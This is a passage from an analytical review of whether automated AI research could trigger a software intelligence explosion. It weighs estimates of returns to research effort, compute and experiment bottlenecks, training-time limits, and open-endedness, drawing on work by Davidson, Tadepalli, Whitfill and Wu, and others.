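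| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 2.5 months | 1.4 months | 25 months |
| 1.9 | 0.72 times as long | 1.1 months | 6 days | 14 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. With *r* at 1.2, growth is hyperbolic, as in Bostrom's example, and infinitely many doublings would take only 37 months in total.

The formula exaggerates how quickly progress changes pace, because twice as many researchers working in parallel make less than twice the progress. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, includes this by multiplying the exponent by a number *p*:

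2<sup>*p*(1/*r* − 1)</sup>

Their middle value for *p* is 0.3, which also accounts for the limited computing power available for experiments. The threshold stays at 1, but the acceleration is much gentler. With *r* at 1.2, each doubling takes 0.97 times as long as the last, and ten doublings take 34 months instead of 25. With *r* at 1.9, they take 27 months instead of 14.

The simple formula also assumes that each improvement speeds up research immediately. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the time one trip around the feedback loop takes the "generation time" and argues that forecasters have neglected it. Allowing for it makes growth that reaches infinity in a finite time harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. Growth could still be faster than exponential without becoming infinite by any date. The six-day doubling in the table, for example,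 would be impossible if developers needed a month to train and check each new system.

The formula also holds *r* constant, although returns must eventually fall as software approaches the best that the hardware allows. It assumes that AI does all the research from the start, so it does not cover the years when people still do part of it.

### Estimates from past progress

To estimate *r*, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast the research workforce has grown. If software efficiency doubled three times while the workforce doubled twice, *r* would be 1.5. Workforce size can stand in for cumulative research effort because both grow at the same rate during steady exponential growth.

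In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) applied this method to three subfields of AI and got central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. The highest was 1.89 for language models, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21. The estimate for computer vision was 1.26, with a range of 0.73 to 2.09, so the vision data are compatible with progress that fades.

According to Chan and colleagues, the pace of AI progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half if *r* stayed at these levels and nothing else held research back. Progress that takes a year at today's pace would then take five weeks. The timing depends on the starting pace as well as on *r*. In the simple formula, with a first doubling of four months, the pace increases tenfold after about 13 months if *r* is 1.9 and after 33 months if it is 1.2.

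*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists an earlier estimate that is below 1. It is for computer chess, at 0.83, with a range of 0.53 to 1.12. Chess is a single game that programmers have worked on for decades, so more of the best ideas may already have been found than in most fields. But AI research could reach a similar point once thousands of automated researchers have worked through the obvious improvements.

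None of these figures shows how much progress more staff alone would have brought, because staff, computing power and training data grew together. In a software intelligence explosion, research labour would grow while the stock of chips stayed the same, and no AI company has ever been in that position.

In a March 2025 report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used evidence from several fields to estimate *r*. In image recognition, for example, the computing power needed to run a leading system at a given level of accuracy fell by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. Their estimates of *r* range from 1 to 4, and they conclude that software has probably improved faster than the effort behind it has grown.

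These estimates of *r* concentrate on efficiency because it is easier to measure than capability. It's hard to say how many doublings of software progress it took to turn GPT-3.5, which continued text, into ChatGPT, which held useful conversations. Leaving such gains out makes *r* too low, but including them requires guessing how many extra copies of the old model one better model is worth.

Davidson and Houlden make that guess, along with several others. They start with an estimate for computer vision and adjust it one step at a time:

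| Adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate, from the efficiency of training vision systems | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable systems | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve systems after the main training run | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer find methods that work only on ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns decline before AI takes over all the research | 1.2 |

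Each adjustment changes *r* by more than 0.2, the gap between the final figure and the threshold. The first, a doubling, is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. Davidson and Houlden therefore use a wide range for *r*, from 0.4 to 3.6, and think it about 60% likely that progress would accelerate. When they leave out capability and count only lower running costs, they get a value between 1 and 2. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* gives the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself.

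### How large and how fast

Even if *r* is above 1 at first, the acceleration might end before it produces much progress. Davidson and Houlden simulated this. Their scenario starts when an AI company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking at 30 times human speed. This is 900 times as much labour, but research would speed up by less because the systems would duplicate some work and share the same chips. A standard economic formula gives a 15-fold speed-up in software progress, but they chose a more cautious range of 2 to 32, centred on 8.

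They also estimate how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They think a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and assume that training the first system able to automate AI research will take about 10<sup>28</sup>. Matching human learning would therefore be a 10,000-fold gain in efficiency. Allowing for uncertainty, they put the gain between 100-fold and 1,000,000-fold.

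Davidson and Houlden think algorithms could then go well beyond human learning. A brain has some 10<sup>14</sup> connections but takes in perhaps 10<sup>9</sup> pieces of data in 30 years, far less for its size than a language model typically gets. AI researchers also spend much of their lives learning things that have nothing to do with AI. Brains have to work with slow signals and local changes to their connections, while a computer can adjust a whole network at once. Davidson and Houlden guess that such advantages would add another 4 to 10 tenfold gains, bringing the total to 6 to 16. That would equal 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent rate of about tenfold a year in effective compute.

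This is probably the least certain part of their analysis. Several of the advantages overlap, and nobody knows whether one algorithm could have them all. They point out that the gains would be much larger than any on record. Training a system like GPT-2 became about a hundred times more efficient in three years, and they don't know of a much bigger rise over any period.

In the simulations, *r* falls steadily from its starting value to zero as software approaches its limit. If *r* starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the limit. If the limit is 11 tenfold gains away, the middle of the simulated range, progress would stop accelerating after about two tenfold gains and continue at a declining pace.

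The simulations produced these results:

| Amount of AI progress, at the recent rate | Chance of fitting it into one year | Chance of fitting it into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

If half of recent progress came from software and half from more computing power, fitting three years of overall progress into one year with a fixed stock of chips requires six years' worth of software improvement.

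Much of the 57% comes from the initial speed-up, so it is not the chance of a self-sustaining explosion. If software progress became eight times as fast and stayed at that pace, a year would bring eight years of software improvement, equal to four years of overall progress, without any further acceleration.

Progress could be very fast even if each doubling takes longer than the last. By Davidson and Houlden's measure, software has recently doubled every three months, so an eightfold speed-up would cut the first doubling to about 11 days. In the simple formula, ten doublings would then take about nine months with *r* at 0.8. If the first doubling took four months instead, ten doublings would take 25 months even with *r* at 1.2. Whether *r* exceeds 1 decides whether progress keeps accelerating, but the length of takeoff may depend more on how fast research goes when AI takes it over.

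Earlier AI systems may already have used up some of that speed-up by finding the easier improvements. Davidson and Houlden tested this with a version of their model in which AI's contribution grows gradually over five years. The chance of fitting three years of progress into one was 59%, almost the same as before, and the chance of fitting ten years of progress into one rose to 32%. They attribute the rise to having assumed higher returns and more distant limits for an earlier starting point. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its exact numbers.

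### Why cheaper AI is not enough

The models above treat every improvement as equivalent to adding some number of researchers. Tadepalli, of the AI governance organisation GovAI, objects that this assumes quantity can substitute for quality. If that were so, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

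Tadepalli's model therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is the amount of research that a given amount of computing power produces on those tasks, so it rises when AI does the same work with less computing power or better work with the same amount. The model holds the number of human researchers and the stock of chips fixed. Research needs a mix of tasks, and doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another.

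Suppose efficiency improves but capability doesn't. AI does its own tasks in ever greater quantities, while people become the bottleneck on the rest. If AI can do a share *α* of the tasks, research output cannot exceed

output of the human team × (1 ÷ (1 − *α*))<sup>1/(1 − *σ*)</sup>

Here *σ* measures how easily one task can substitute for another, and Tadepalli sets it at 0.61. If AI can do half the tasks, unlimited computing power raises output to only about six times the human team's. If AI can do 90% of them, the limit is about 370 times.

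Now suppose AI becomes more capable but no more efficient. It can do more tasks, but the company has to spread the same computing power across all of them. If the company's chips supply as much labour as 1,000 researchers and it also employs 1,000 people, it can never get more than 2,000 researchers' worth of work, however many tasks AI can do. More efficient software would raise that limit by letting the same chips run more automated researchers.

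An explosion therefore requires both of these conditions:

- Efficiency return above 1: each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles the efficiency of AI labour.
- Capability return above 1: each doubling of research effort more than doubles the ceiling that human-only tasks impose.

The lower of the two returns eventually sets the pace, so a very high capability return can't make up for a poor efficiency return.

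**Efficiency.** Tadepalli combines four measurements of how quickly AI gets cheaper at a fixed task. Half the weight goes to the falling price of running openly available models at a given score on graduate-level science questions, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The other half goes to three estimates of training efficiency. Together they imply that efficiency rises about 2.5-fold a year, or 1.33 doublings. Staff at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022, or 1.24 doublings:

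1.33 ÷ 1.24 = 1.07

**Capability.** Nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks and which of them AI can do, so Tadepalli infers the trend from METR's "time horizon". This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it, that an AI system completes half the time. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Since 2023 the time horizon has doubled every 131 days, or 2.79 times a year.
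2. Better software accounts for about 46% of this growth and larger training runs for the rest. Software alone would give 1.28 doublings a year.
3. Long tasks make up a predictably shrinking share of the work. Each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of what only people could do before, so the human-only share halves 1.68 times a year.
4. Because the ceiling rises faster than the human-only share falls, the ceiling doubles about 4.3 times a year.
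5. Dividing by 1.24 doublings of research staff gives a capability return of about 3.45.

At these values, each doubling of research effort raises the ceiling 11-fold but makes AI labour only 2.1 times as efficient. The second figure must be more than 2 for an explosion to occur. Tadepalli calculates that cutting the efficiency return by about 6% would prevent one.

The inputs are far too uncertain to put much weight on that margin. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from a range of plausible values. In 95% of them, the efficiency return fell between 0.45 and 2.52, and the capability return between 0.60 and 8.22. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the simulations, only the capability return did in 37%, only the efficiency return did in 7%, and neither did in 7%.

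The 49% would have been different if Tadepalli had chosen different ranges, so it is not a forecast that an explosion is about as likely as not. A more robust result is that efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations. The rate of efficiency progress alone accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion would happen. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress exploded, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

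The capability return looks comfortably high, but the estimate relies on a long extrapolation. Tadepalli estimated the pattern of task lengths from 96 tasks that people completed for METR. Only 15 took longer than four hours and none took longer than 18.5 hours, while a real research project may take months. METR's tasks are also clearly defined and automatically scored, so they leave out much of the open-ended work that people might find hardest to hand over to AI.

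The formula is also sensitive to its inputs. Nobody has measured *σ* for AI research, and the figure of 0.61 comes from a model of the whole economy. If tasks could not substitute for one another at all, the capability return would fall from 3.45 to about 1.35. If long tasks also made up as large a share of the work as Tadepalli's most pessimistic estimate suggests, the return would fall to about 0.5, and capability would be the obstacle.

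The model leaves out two possibilities that would make an explosion more likely. In the model, AI never takes over every research task, although some forecasters expect almost complete automation within a few years. The model also treats an AI that chooses research directions better than any person as only a gain in efficiency on one task, whereas much of the acceleration in *AI 2027* comes from such superhuman judgement.

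The model counts only the chips that run automated researchers and ignores those needed for experiments and training runs. This is its most important omission, and it works in the opposite direction. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far research labour can replace computing power for experiments, but two versions of their model produced conflicting results.

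### Naam's weak loop

The futurist Ramez Naam is much more sceptical. In September 2026 he argued that, on the best current data, the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, "let alone run away". He still expects AI to progress far faster than almost any other technology, and he acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

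Naam uses a model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. According to METR (2026), the paper, by two METR researchers and seven other economists, works through a series of simple models of how AI might accelerate AI research. Like Tadepalli's work, it distinguishes capability from efficiency. But it focuses on directly measuring how each part of the feedback loop responds to the others, while Tadepalli builds up these responses from individual research tasks. Tadepalli's method can make more use of historical data but requires more assumptions.

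A loop that looks 5 to 10 times too weak today is compatible with an *r* above 1. The simple formula assumes that doubling the efficiency of AI software doubles the research effort, which is true only if AI does all the research. Suppose instead that effort grows in proportion to *S*<sup>*e*</sup>, where *e* is between 0 and 1. The time each doubling takes then changes by a factor of

2<sup>1/*r* − *e*</sup>

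and progress accelerates only if *r* × *e* is greater than 1. If Naam's loop strength means this product, it is now between 0.1 and 0.2. With *r* at 1.2, *e* would be between about 0.08 and 0.17. Doubling the efficiency of AI software would then increase total research effort by only 6% to 12%, which is plausible while people still do much of the work.

Tadepalli's model also implies that the loop is weak today. Chan and colleagues report that, by August 2026, AI completed 26% of research and development work at Anthropic with only high-level human supervision. If AI could do that share of the tasks and no more, unlimited computing power would raise research output only about 2.2-fold. That limit would rise steeply as AI took over the remaining tasks. A loop several times too weak to sustain itself in 2026 could therefore become self-sustaining later, provided its efficiency return was above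 1.

Naam questions whether even fully autonomous self-improvement would lead to runaway progress. He argues that AI companies need exponentially more resources to keep up the present pace, and may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. He also sees no sign that progress is accelerating.

The estimates of *r* already divide progress by the growth in research inputs, so the need for more resources is not an additional objection to them. But the estimates do depend on which inputs they count. Ho and Whitfill, for instance, found that research inputs grow faster when computing power for experiments is counted alongside staff than when only staff are counted.

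### The inputs behind the disagreement

Changing one input at a time in Tadepalli's efficiency calculation gives very different results:

| Choice of input | Efficiency doublings a year | Research-input doublings a year | Efficiency return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli's central figures | 1.33 | 1.24 | 1.07 |
| Efficiency from the price of running open models | 1.69 | 1.24 | 1.36 |
| Efficiency from only those gains that appear at every scale | 0.13 | 1.24 | 0.10 |
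| Research inputs include computing power for experiments | 1.33 | 1.66 | 0.80 |
| Research inputs are all research and engineering staff in the sector | 1.33 | 0.30 | 4.4 |

In the row with a return of 0.10, the loop is ten times too weak even with full automation. That return comes from a study that retrained older language models with and without individual innovations. Efficiency rose 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023, and all but about 2.6-fold of that gain came from innovations whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. This pattern is why Erdil doubts that software would keep improving at its current rate on a fixed stock of chips.

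But 0.10 is probably too low for an explosion that starts at a leading company. Its automated researchers would apply any new method at the very large scale the company had already reached, where such innovations help most. The central figure is probably too high, because the measured gains relied partly on training runs getting larger every year. The true figure for a fixed stock of chips could be above or below 1.

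The choice of research inputs matters almost as much. Staff at the leading companies have more than doubled each year, but research and engineering staff across the whole sector have grown only about 23% a year. If the leading companies benefit from ideas developed elsewhere, counting only their own staff overstates the growth in research effort and understates *r*. Many of the new staff may also work on products and sales, which would make the estimate of *r* too low as well. Counting computing power for experiments as an input lowers the estimate, and that alone takes Tadepalli's central figure below the threshold.

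AI companies have most of the data that could narrow these ranges. The most useful data would be a yearly record of how much computing power their best models need to reach the same results. It would have to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of cheaper hardware, and from that of larger training runs, because a developer can spend more on training to get a small model that is cheap to run. Tadepalli's main figure comes from a small set of open models over about a year and a half, and progress inside the leading companies may be quite different.

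Researchers also need to know which inputs produced those gains. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies report how they divide research spending among staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for automated researchers. Comparing the growth of each input with the growth in efficiency would give a better estimate of *r* than headcount does.

Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 categories of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each, but it has published only the totals. If it repeated the ratings every few months and published them for each category, they could show whether the share of work done only by humans is shrinking as fast as METR's time horizons suggest, and which tasks remain.

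An experiment could show what happens when research labour grows and computing power doesn't, which none of these records would. A company could give several teams the same research problem and computing budget, vary the number of automated researchers on each team, and compare the efficiency gains. It could also give some teams last year's model and others the newest one. The difference in their output would show how much a better model adds to research now, which is the link in the loop that *e* describes.

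## Do experiments, compute and training time cap the pace?

High returns to research effort won't cause an intelligence explosion if researchers spend most of their time waiting for computing power. They can rarely tell whether a new training method is better without training a model with it. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) writes that researchers need computing power to find out which of their ideas work, and that computing power is of no use without researchers to come up with experiments worth running.

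Denain and Wu explain that before the final training run that produces a named model, companies use computing power for experiments of various sizes, synthetic data and models they never release. If a company went from 2,000 researchers to 2 million automated ones without buying more chips, each researcher would have at most a thousandth as much computing power for experiments as before, and probably less, because automated researchers also need chips to run on.

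### How a ceiling arises

Economists describe inputs that depend on each other with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution production function, the kind of formula that Davidson used for the whole economy. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), also by Davidson, applies it to AI research:

pace = (*α* × *C*<sup>*ρ*</sup> + (1 − *α*) × *L*<sup>*ρ*</sup>)<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>

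Here *L* is cognitive labour and *C* is computing power for research. Both equal 1 today, so the pace of software progress is also 1. The weight *α* reflects how much of the work depends on computing power, and *ρ* (rho) measures how easily labour can replace it.

If *ρ* is above 0, enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips. At exactly 0 the formula becomes *C*<sup>*α*</sup> × *L*<sup>1−*α*</sup>, so more labour always helps, though each addition helps less. Below 0, labour and chips are complements. As *L* grows, *L*<sup>*ρ*</sup> shrinks towards zero and only the term for chips remains, which leaves a ceiling:

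maximum pace = *α*<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>

With equal weights and *ρ* at −0.4, this gives

0.5<sup>1/−0.4</sup> = 2<sup>2.5</sup> ≈ 5.7

Ten times as much labour makes progress 2.4 times as fast, a hundred times as much makes it 3.9 times as fast, and no amount gets it past 5.7 times today's pace.

The −0.4 comes from a study of American manufacturing that researchers at Epoch AI used as a guide. Davidson reports that economists' estimates run from −1.2 to −0.15. The choice makes an enormous difference to the ceiling:

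| *ρ* | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Pace with 1,000,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.15 | 13 | 46 | 102 |
| −0.1 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 32 | 1,000 | None |

Halving *ρ* squares the ceiling, so a small error in measuring *ρ* can change the estimated maximum speed-up from modest to vast. The error matters much less early on. With a thousand times the labour, the pace at *ρ* = −0.1 is less than twice the pace at *ρ* = −0.2, even though the ceiling is 32 times as high.

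At the ceiling of 5.7 times today's pace, a decade of software progress would take 21 months. But the formula leaves out the rising difficulty of research. Once extra labour has stopped helping, each further improvement still needs more experiments than the last, and the same chips have to run them. Progress would therefore peak below the ceiling and then slow.

### Evidence from AI companies' spending

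Factories may be a poor guide to AI research, so Whitfill and Wu studied AI companies instead. Their data cover 27 company-years up to 2024, starting in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for the Chinese company DeepSeek. They estimate how easily chips can replace researchers from how companies respond to prices. If replacement is easy, a company should buy far more computing power per employee when computing gets cheaper relative to wages. If it is hard, the ratio should barely change.

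Whitfill and Wu estimate *σ*, the elasticity of substitution between labour and chips. The two are substitutes if *σ* is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Using raw computing power as the input, they found a *σ* of 2.58, which would mean that compute does not cap the pace.

They then replaced raw computing power with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest training runs. This gave an estimate of −0.10 for *σ*. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If *σ* is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of large experiments also grows.

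The answer reverses because computing got cheaper while large experiments got more expensive. If the price of computing falls tenfold while the largest training run grows a thousandfold, an experiment at 1% of the largest run's size costs a hundred times as much as before. Over the decade, companies devoted a growing share of their research spending to computing. If they needed raw computing power, which was getting cheaper, the growing share is consistent with computing being able to replace staff. But if they needed large experiments, which were getting more expensive, it suggests that they couldn't do without them.

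Under the frontier-experiments version, a software intelligence explosion is very unlikely. It would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, in which case a fixed team of human researchers could set one off. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible.

The data are weakest on research computing, which this version depends on. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for it, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, a ratio that The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments the same for every company in every year. They acknowledge that the resulting estimate "could be badly wrong". Their headcounts also mix researchers with other staff, and they pieced together many of the wages from job postings and salary websites.

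Better figures are becoming available. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) breaks down how the company allocates its computing power. A few years of such reports from several companies would remove the need to assume a constant ratio.

### Getting more from the same chips

Davidson thinks *ρ* is probably between −0.2 and 0 for AI research, higher than nearly all the economists' estimates. He thinks this in large part because researchers need experiments, and need chips only to run them. When AI software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs therefore grow during a software intelligence explosion, even though the stock of chips doesn't.

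Sceptics answer that only experiments near the size of the largest training runs count, and that better software doesn't let a company run more of them. A company that can train models with less compute will train better models, so its largest runs won't get smaller.

Davidson replies that researchers may learn to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments. Davidson also notes that over the past ten years, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than before. If those experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and Davidson sees no sign that it did.

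For some ideas, small experiments have been a poor guide to results at large scale. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". An idea can also fail at small scale but work at large scale. Training a model as weak as GPT-2 to reason step by step would probably have been a waste of time, so a laboratory confined to small models might have dropped one of the most valuable ideas of the decade. Automated researchers could get better at predicting which results will carry over, but they would need some large experiments to learn whether their predictions were right.

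More efficient experiments would also help. Researchers could design tests that answer several questions at once, stop failing runs early and rewrite code to use each chip more fully. But these savings are limited. If better planning let a company skip nine out of ten of its experiments, the same chips could support ten times as much research, but the company could make that gain only once.

The economists' estimates also measure only the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times, which is already slightly more than the 5.7 times that unlimited labour can achieve with *ρ* at −0.4. Eight guesses are thin evidence, but anyone who accepts the 5.7 ceiling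 has to believe that the median guess is too high.

The estimates are also weak because they come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while an explosion would raise it by several orders of magnitude. Over longer periods, industries also reorganise around whatever is plentiful, and *ρ* moves closer to 0. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI could reorganise research within days or weeks. That seems optimistic, because testing a new way of doing research also takes experiments.

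The two sides' estimates are closer than their arguments suggest. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could rise 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. The Epoch AI essay, which leans towards the view that bottlenecks are strong, puts the chance of a similar amount of software progress in a year at about 15%.

Recent experience at Anthropic doesn't decide between them. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent AI research there from accelerating further over the next year. But a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips, as Tadepalli points out, and companies could still buy more in 2026. In a software intelligence explosion, progress would have to continue without additional chips.

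### Waiting for a model to train

Even with plenty of chips for experiments, a new model takes time to train. The initial run on text can last three months or more. If each generation of AI needed a run that long, and one run had to finish before the next could start, there would be at most four generations a year. For efficiency to rise 100,000-fold in a year, each generation would need to be about 18 times as efficient as the one before.

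A company can choose shorter runs, though. Suppose its software becomes 16 times as efficient. It could train a model with 16 times the effective compute in another three months, or reproduce the old model in under six days. It could also split the gain and train one with four times the effective compute in about three weeks. Training time therefore slows the loop but doesn't stop it, because the company can accept a less capable model in each generation to get the next one sooner.

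Many leading models are also smaller than outsiders had assumed. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models that it released in 2026 with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Jared Kaplan is the company's chief science officer. The figure includes the training that follows the initial run, though one commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the largest models may still exceed it. A cluster of 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each doing about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, needs about 58 days for 10<sup>26</sup> operations:

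10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (50,000 × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) = 5,000,000 seconds

A cluster ten times as powerful could in principle finish in six days, but its owner would have to stop using it to run experiments and serve customers.

Developers can also improve one model repeatedly after its initial training. The evidence compares a model's pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts text before any later training, with its eventual ability. In Kaplan's figures, as the Japanese site oaoage summarises them in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of capabilities. The gap was bigger between OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss but scored only 137.

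On these figures, later training improved OpenAI's models more than a much better initial training run did. A software intelligence explosion could therefore begin without a new initial run, with automated researchers writing new practice tasks and retraining the same model every few weeks. It is unknown how much the model could improve this way before it needed a better initial run.

Later training also takes time, because a model can't learn from the outcome of a task until it has finished it. If each task takes a day, a hundred successive rounds of practice take a hundred days. More chips let the model attempt more tasks in each round, but only faster thinking or shorter tasks would shorten the round.

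Some gains need no further training. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) describes models that keep getting better at a task when given far more computing power than they used on any one task in training. A company could use this to get better research from an existing model immediately. But each automated researcher would then occupy more chips, leaving fewer for everything else.

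### Where past gains came from

Past software progress is a guide to progress with a fixed stock of chips only if it didn't depend on larger training runs. Epoch AI estimates recent software progress at roughly tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold. At tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier. The two models' algorithms don't look different enough to account for that gain.

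One possible explanation is that some innovations help more as training runs grow. The study that retrained older language models, the source of Tadepalli's lowest efficiency return, compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of network. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10<sup>15</sup> operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. Extending the trend to 10<sup>23</sup> gives a gain of more than 20,000 times. If so, companies kept getting larger gains from one old invention by training bigger models. That would also undermine Davidson's historical argument, because growth in training runs could have kept measured progress high while near-frontier experiments became scarcer.

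But the trend is based on very small models. The largest experiments used 10<sup>18</sup> operations, so the 20,000-fold figure requires extrapolating over five orders of magnitude.

Patel and Han (2026) tested the other explanation, better data, in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They then trained models with different combinations of the two, using up to 10<sup>19</sup> operations. Over the period, better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient.

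The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. This is slower than the threefold annual gain that Genewein and colleagues use. The 44-fold estimate leaves out later training, which has brought much of the recent improvement, but it shows substantial progress at a fixed and very modest scale.

Data work might also suit automated researchers, who could try thousands of ways of filtering text and see which produce better models. Patel and Han warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have room to absorb poor text as well as good. They also think better recipes mattered mainly because they made enormous training runs possible, a benefit that can't be measured by testing efficiency on small models.

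Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. If models that advanced the frontier were trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ever larger training runs can't be the main reason for their progress. This weakens the argument that software progress would stall as soon as training runs stopped growing. It is much weaker evidence about the computing power needed for experiments, because the 10<sup>26</sup> figure covers only the training of the released models. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

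Companies could directly measure how scale affects efficiency gains. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates the method with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. The company then uses the 2026 methods to train a model at the 2025 scale. Matching that smaller model with the 2025 methods would take 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so the gain at that scale is only 2.5-fold.

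Davidson thinks the bias is small in practice, because AI companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time. In the invented example, which compares models a year apart, the correction removes about a quarter of the doublings in efficiency. A reduction of that size would bring an estimate like Tadepalli's 1.07 below the threshold of 1.

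### An experiment that could settle it

Comparing teams with equal computing budgets but different numbers of automated researchers could also measure *ρ*, if a company made those numbers differ greatly. With ten times the labour, the formula predicts progress 2.4 times as fast if *ρ* is −0.4 and 3.2 times as fast if it is 0, a gap that chance differences between teams could easily hide. With a thousand times the labour, it predicts progress 4.9 and 32 times as fast, respectively.

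The company would also have to vary the size of the experiments. Some teams could be limited to models a thousandth the size of the final one, while others spent the same budget on a few models a tenth of its size. The company would then train a full-size model with each team's best method and measure how much computing power the method saved. If the teams limited to tiny models did just as well, researchers would not need near-frontier experiments, and Whitfill and Wu's more optimistic estimate would be the better guide. If their methods failed at full size, adding researchers without adding chips would soon stop helping.

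The full-size tests need the most computing power, but a leading company could supply it. Eight tests at 10<sup>25</sup> operations each would use less than one training run of 10<sup>26</sup>. The teams would need to keep working until they had exhausted the easy improvements, since a bottleneck might appear only after that.

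## Open-ended problems: judgement, new concepts and research taste

Researchers can score a new training method by how much computing power it saves, but they have no comparable score for a theory of gravity, a choice of research topic or a plan for rescuing a failing school. If AI improves quickly only where such a score exists, automated research could produce systems that are very good at programming and mathematics but ordinary at much else, and takeoff would still be incomplete.

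### What makes a process open-ended

Hughes and colleagues gave a formal account of open-endedness in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024). They treat it as a property of a system that keeps producing things, such as game strategies, proofs or designs, and define it relative to an observer who tries to predict what comes next. Let *ℓ*(*t*, *T*) be the observer's expected error in predicting output number *T* after studying the first *t* outputs. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

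- Novelty: for any fixed *t*, however far the series has run, a still less predictable output lies ahead.
- Learnability: for any given output *T*, the error falls as *t* grows, so studying more of the series helps.

A stream of random digits isn't learnable, because past digits don't help predict later ones, and a clock's readings aren't novel, because anyone who understands the clock can predict every future reading.

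Whether a system counts as open-ended under this definition depends on the observer. AlphaZero's play becomes novel to an average Go player earlier in its training than to an expert. At some point the average player can no longer improve by studying it, so it is no longer learnable for that player. For any fixed observer, though, the definition is objective, and researchers could test it by experiment.

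An open-ended system, meaning one that keeps producing novel and learnable work, is different from an open-ended problem, but the two ideas are related. A system that pursues one fixed goal eventually runs out of new things to do. A research field can continue for centuries because its answers lead to further questions, and an open-ended system would have to find such questions too.

Hughes and colleagues also ask whether a system could be its own observer. If so, its work might remain learnable to the system long after people could no longer follow it. People would find the results unpredictable and could not easily tell progress from noise.

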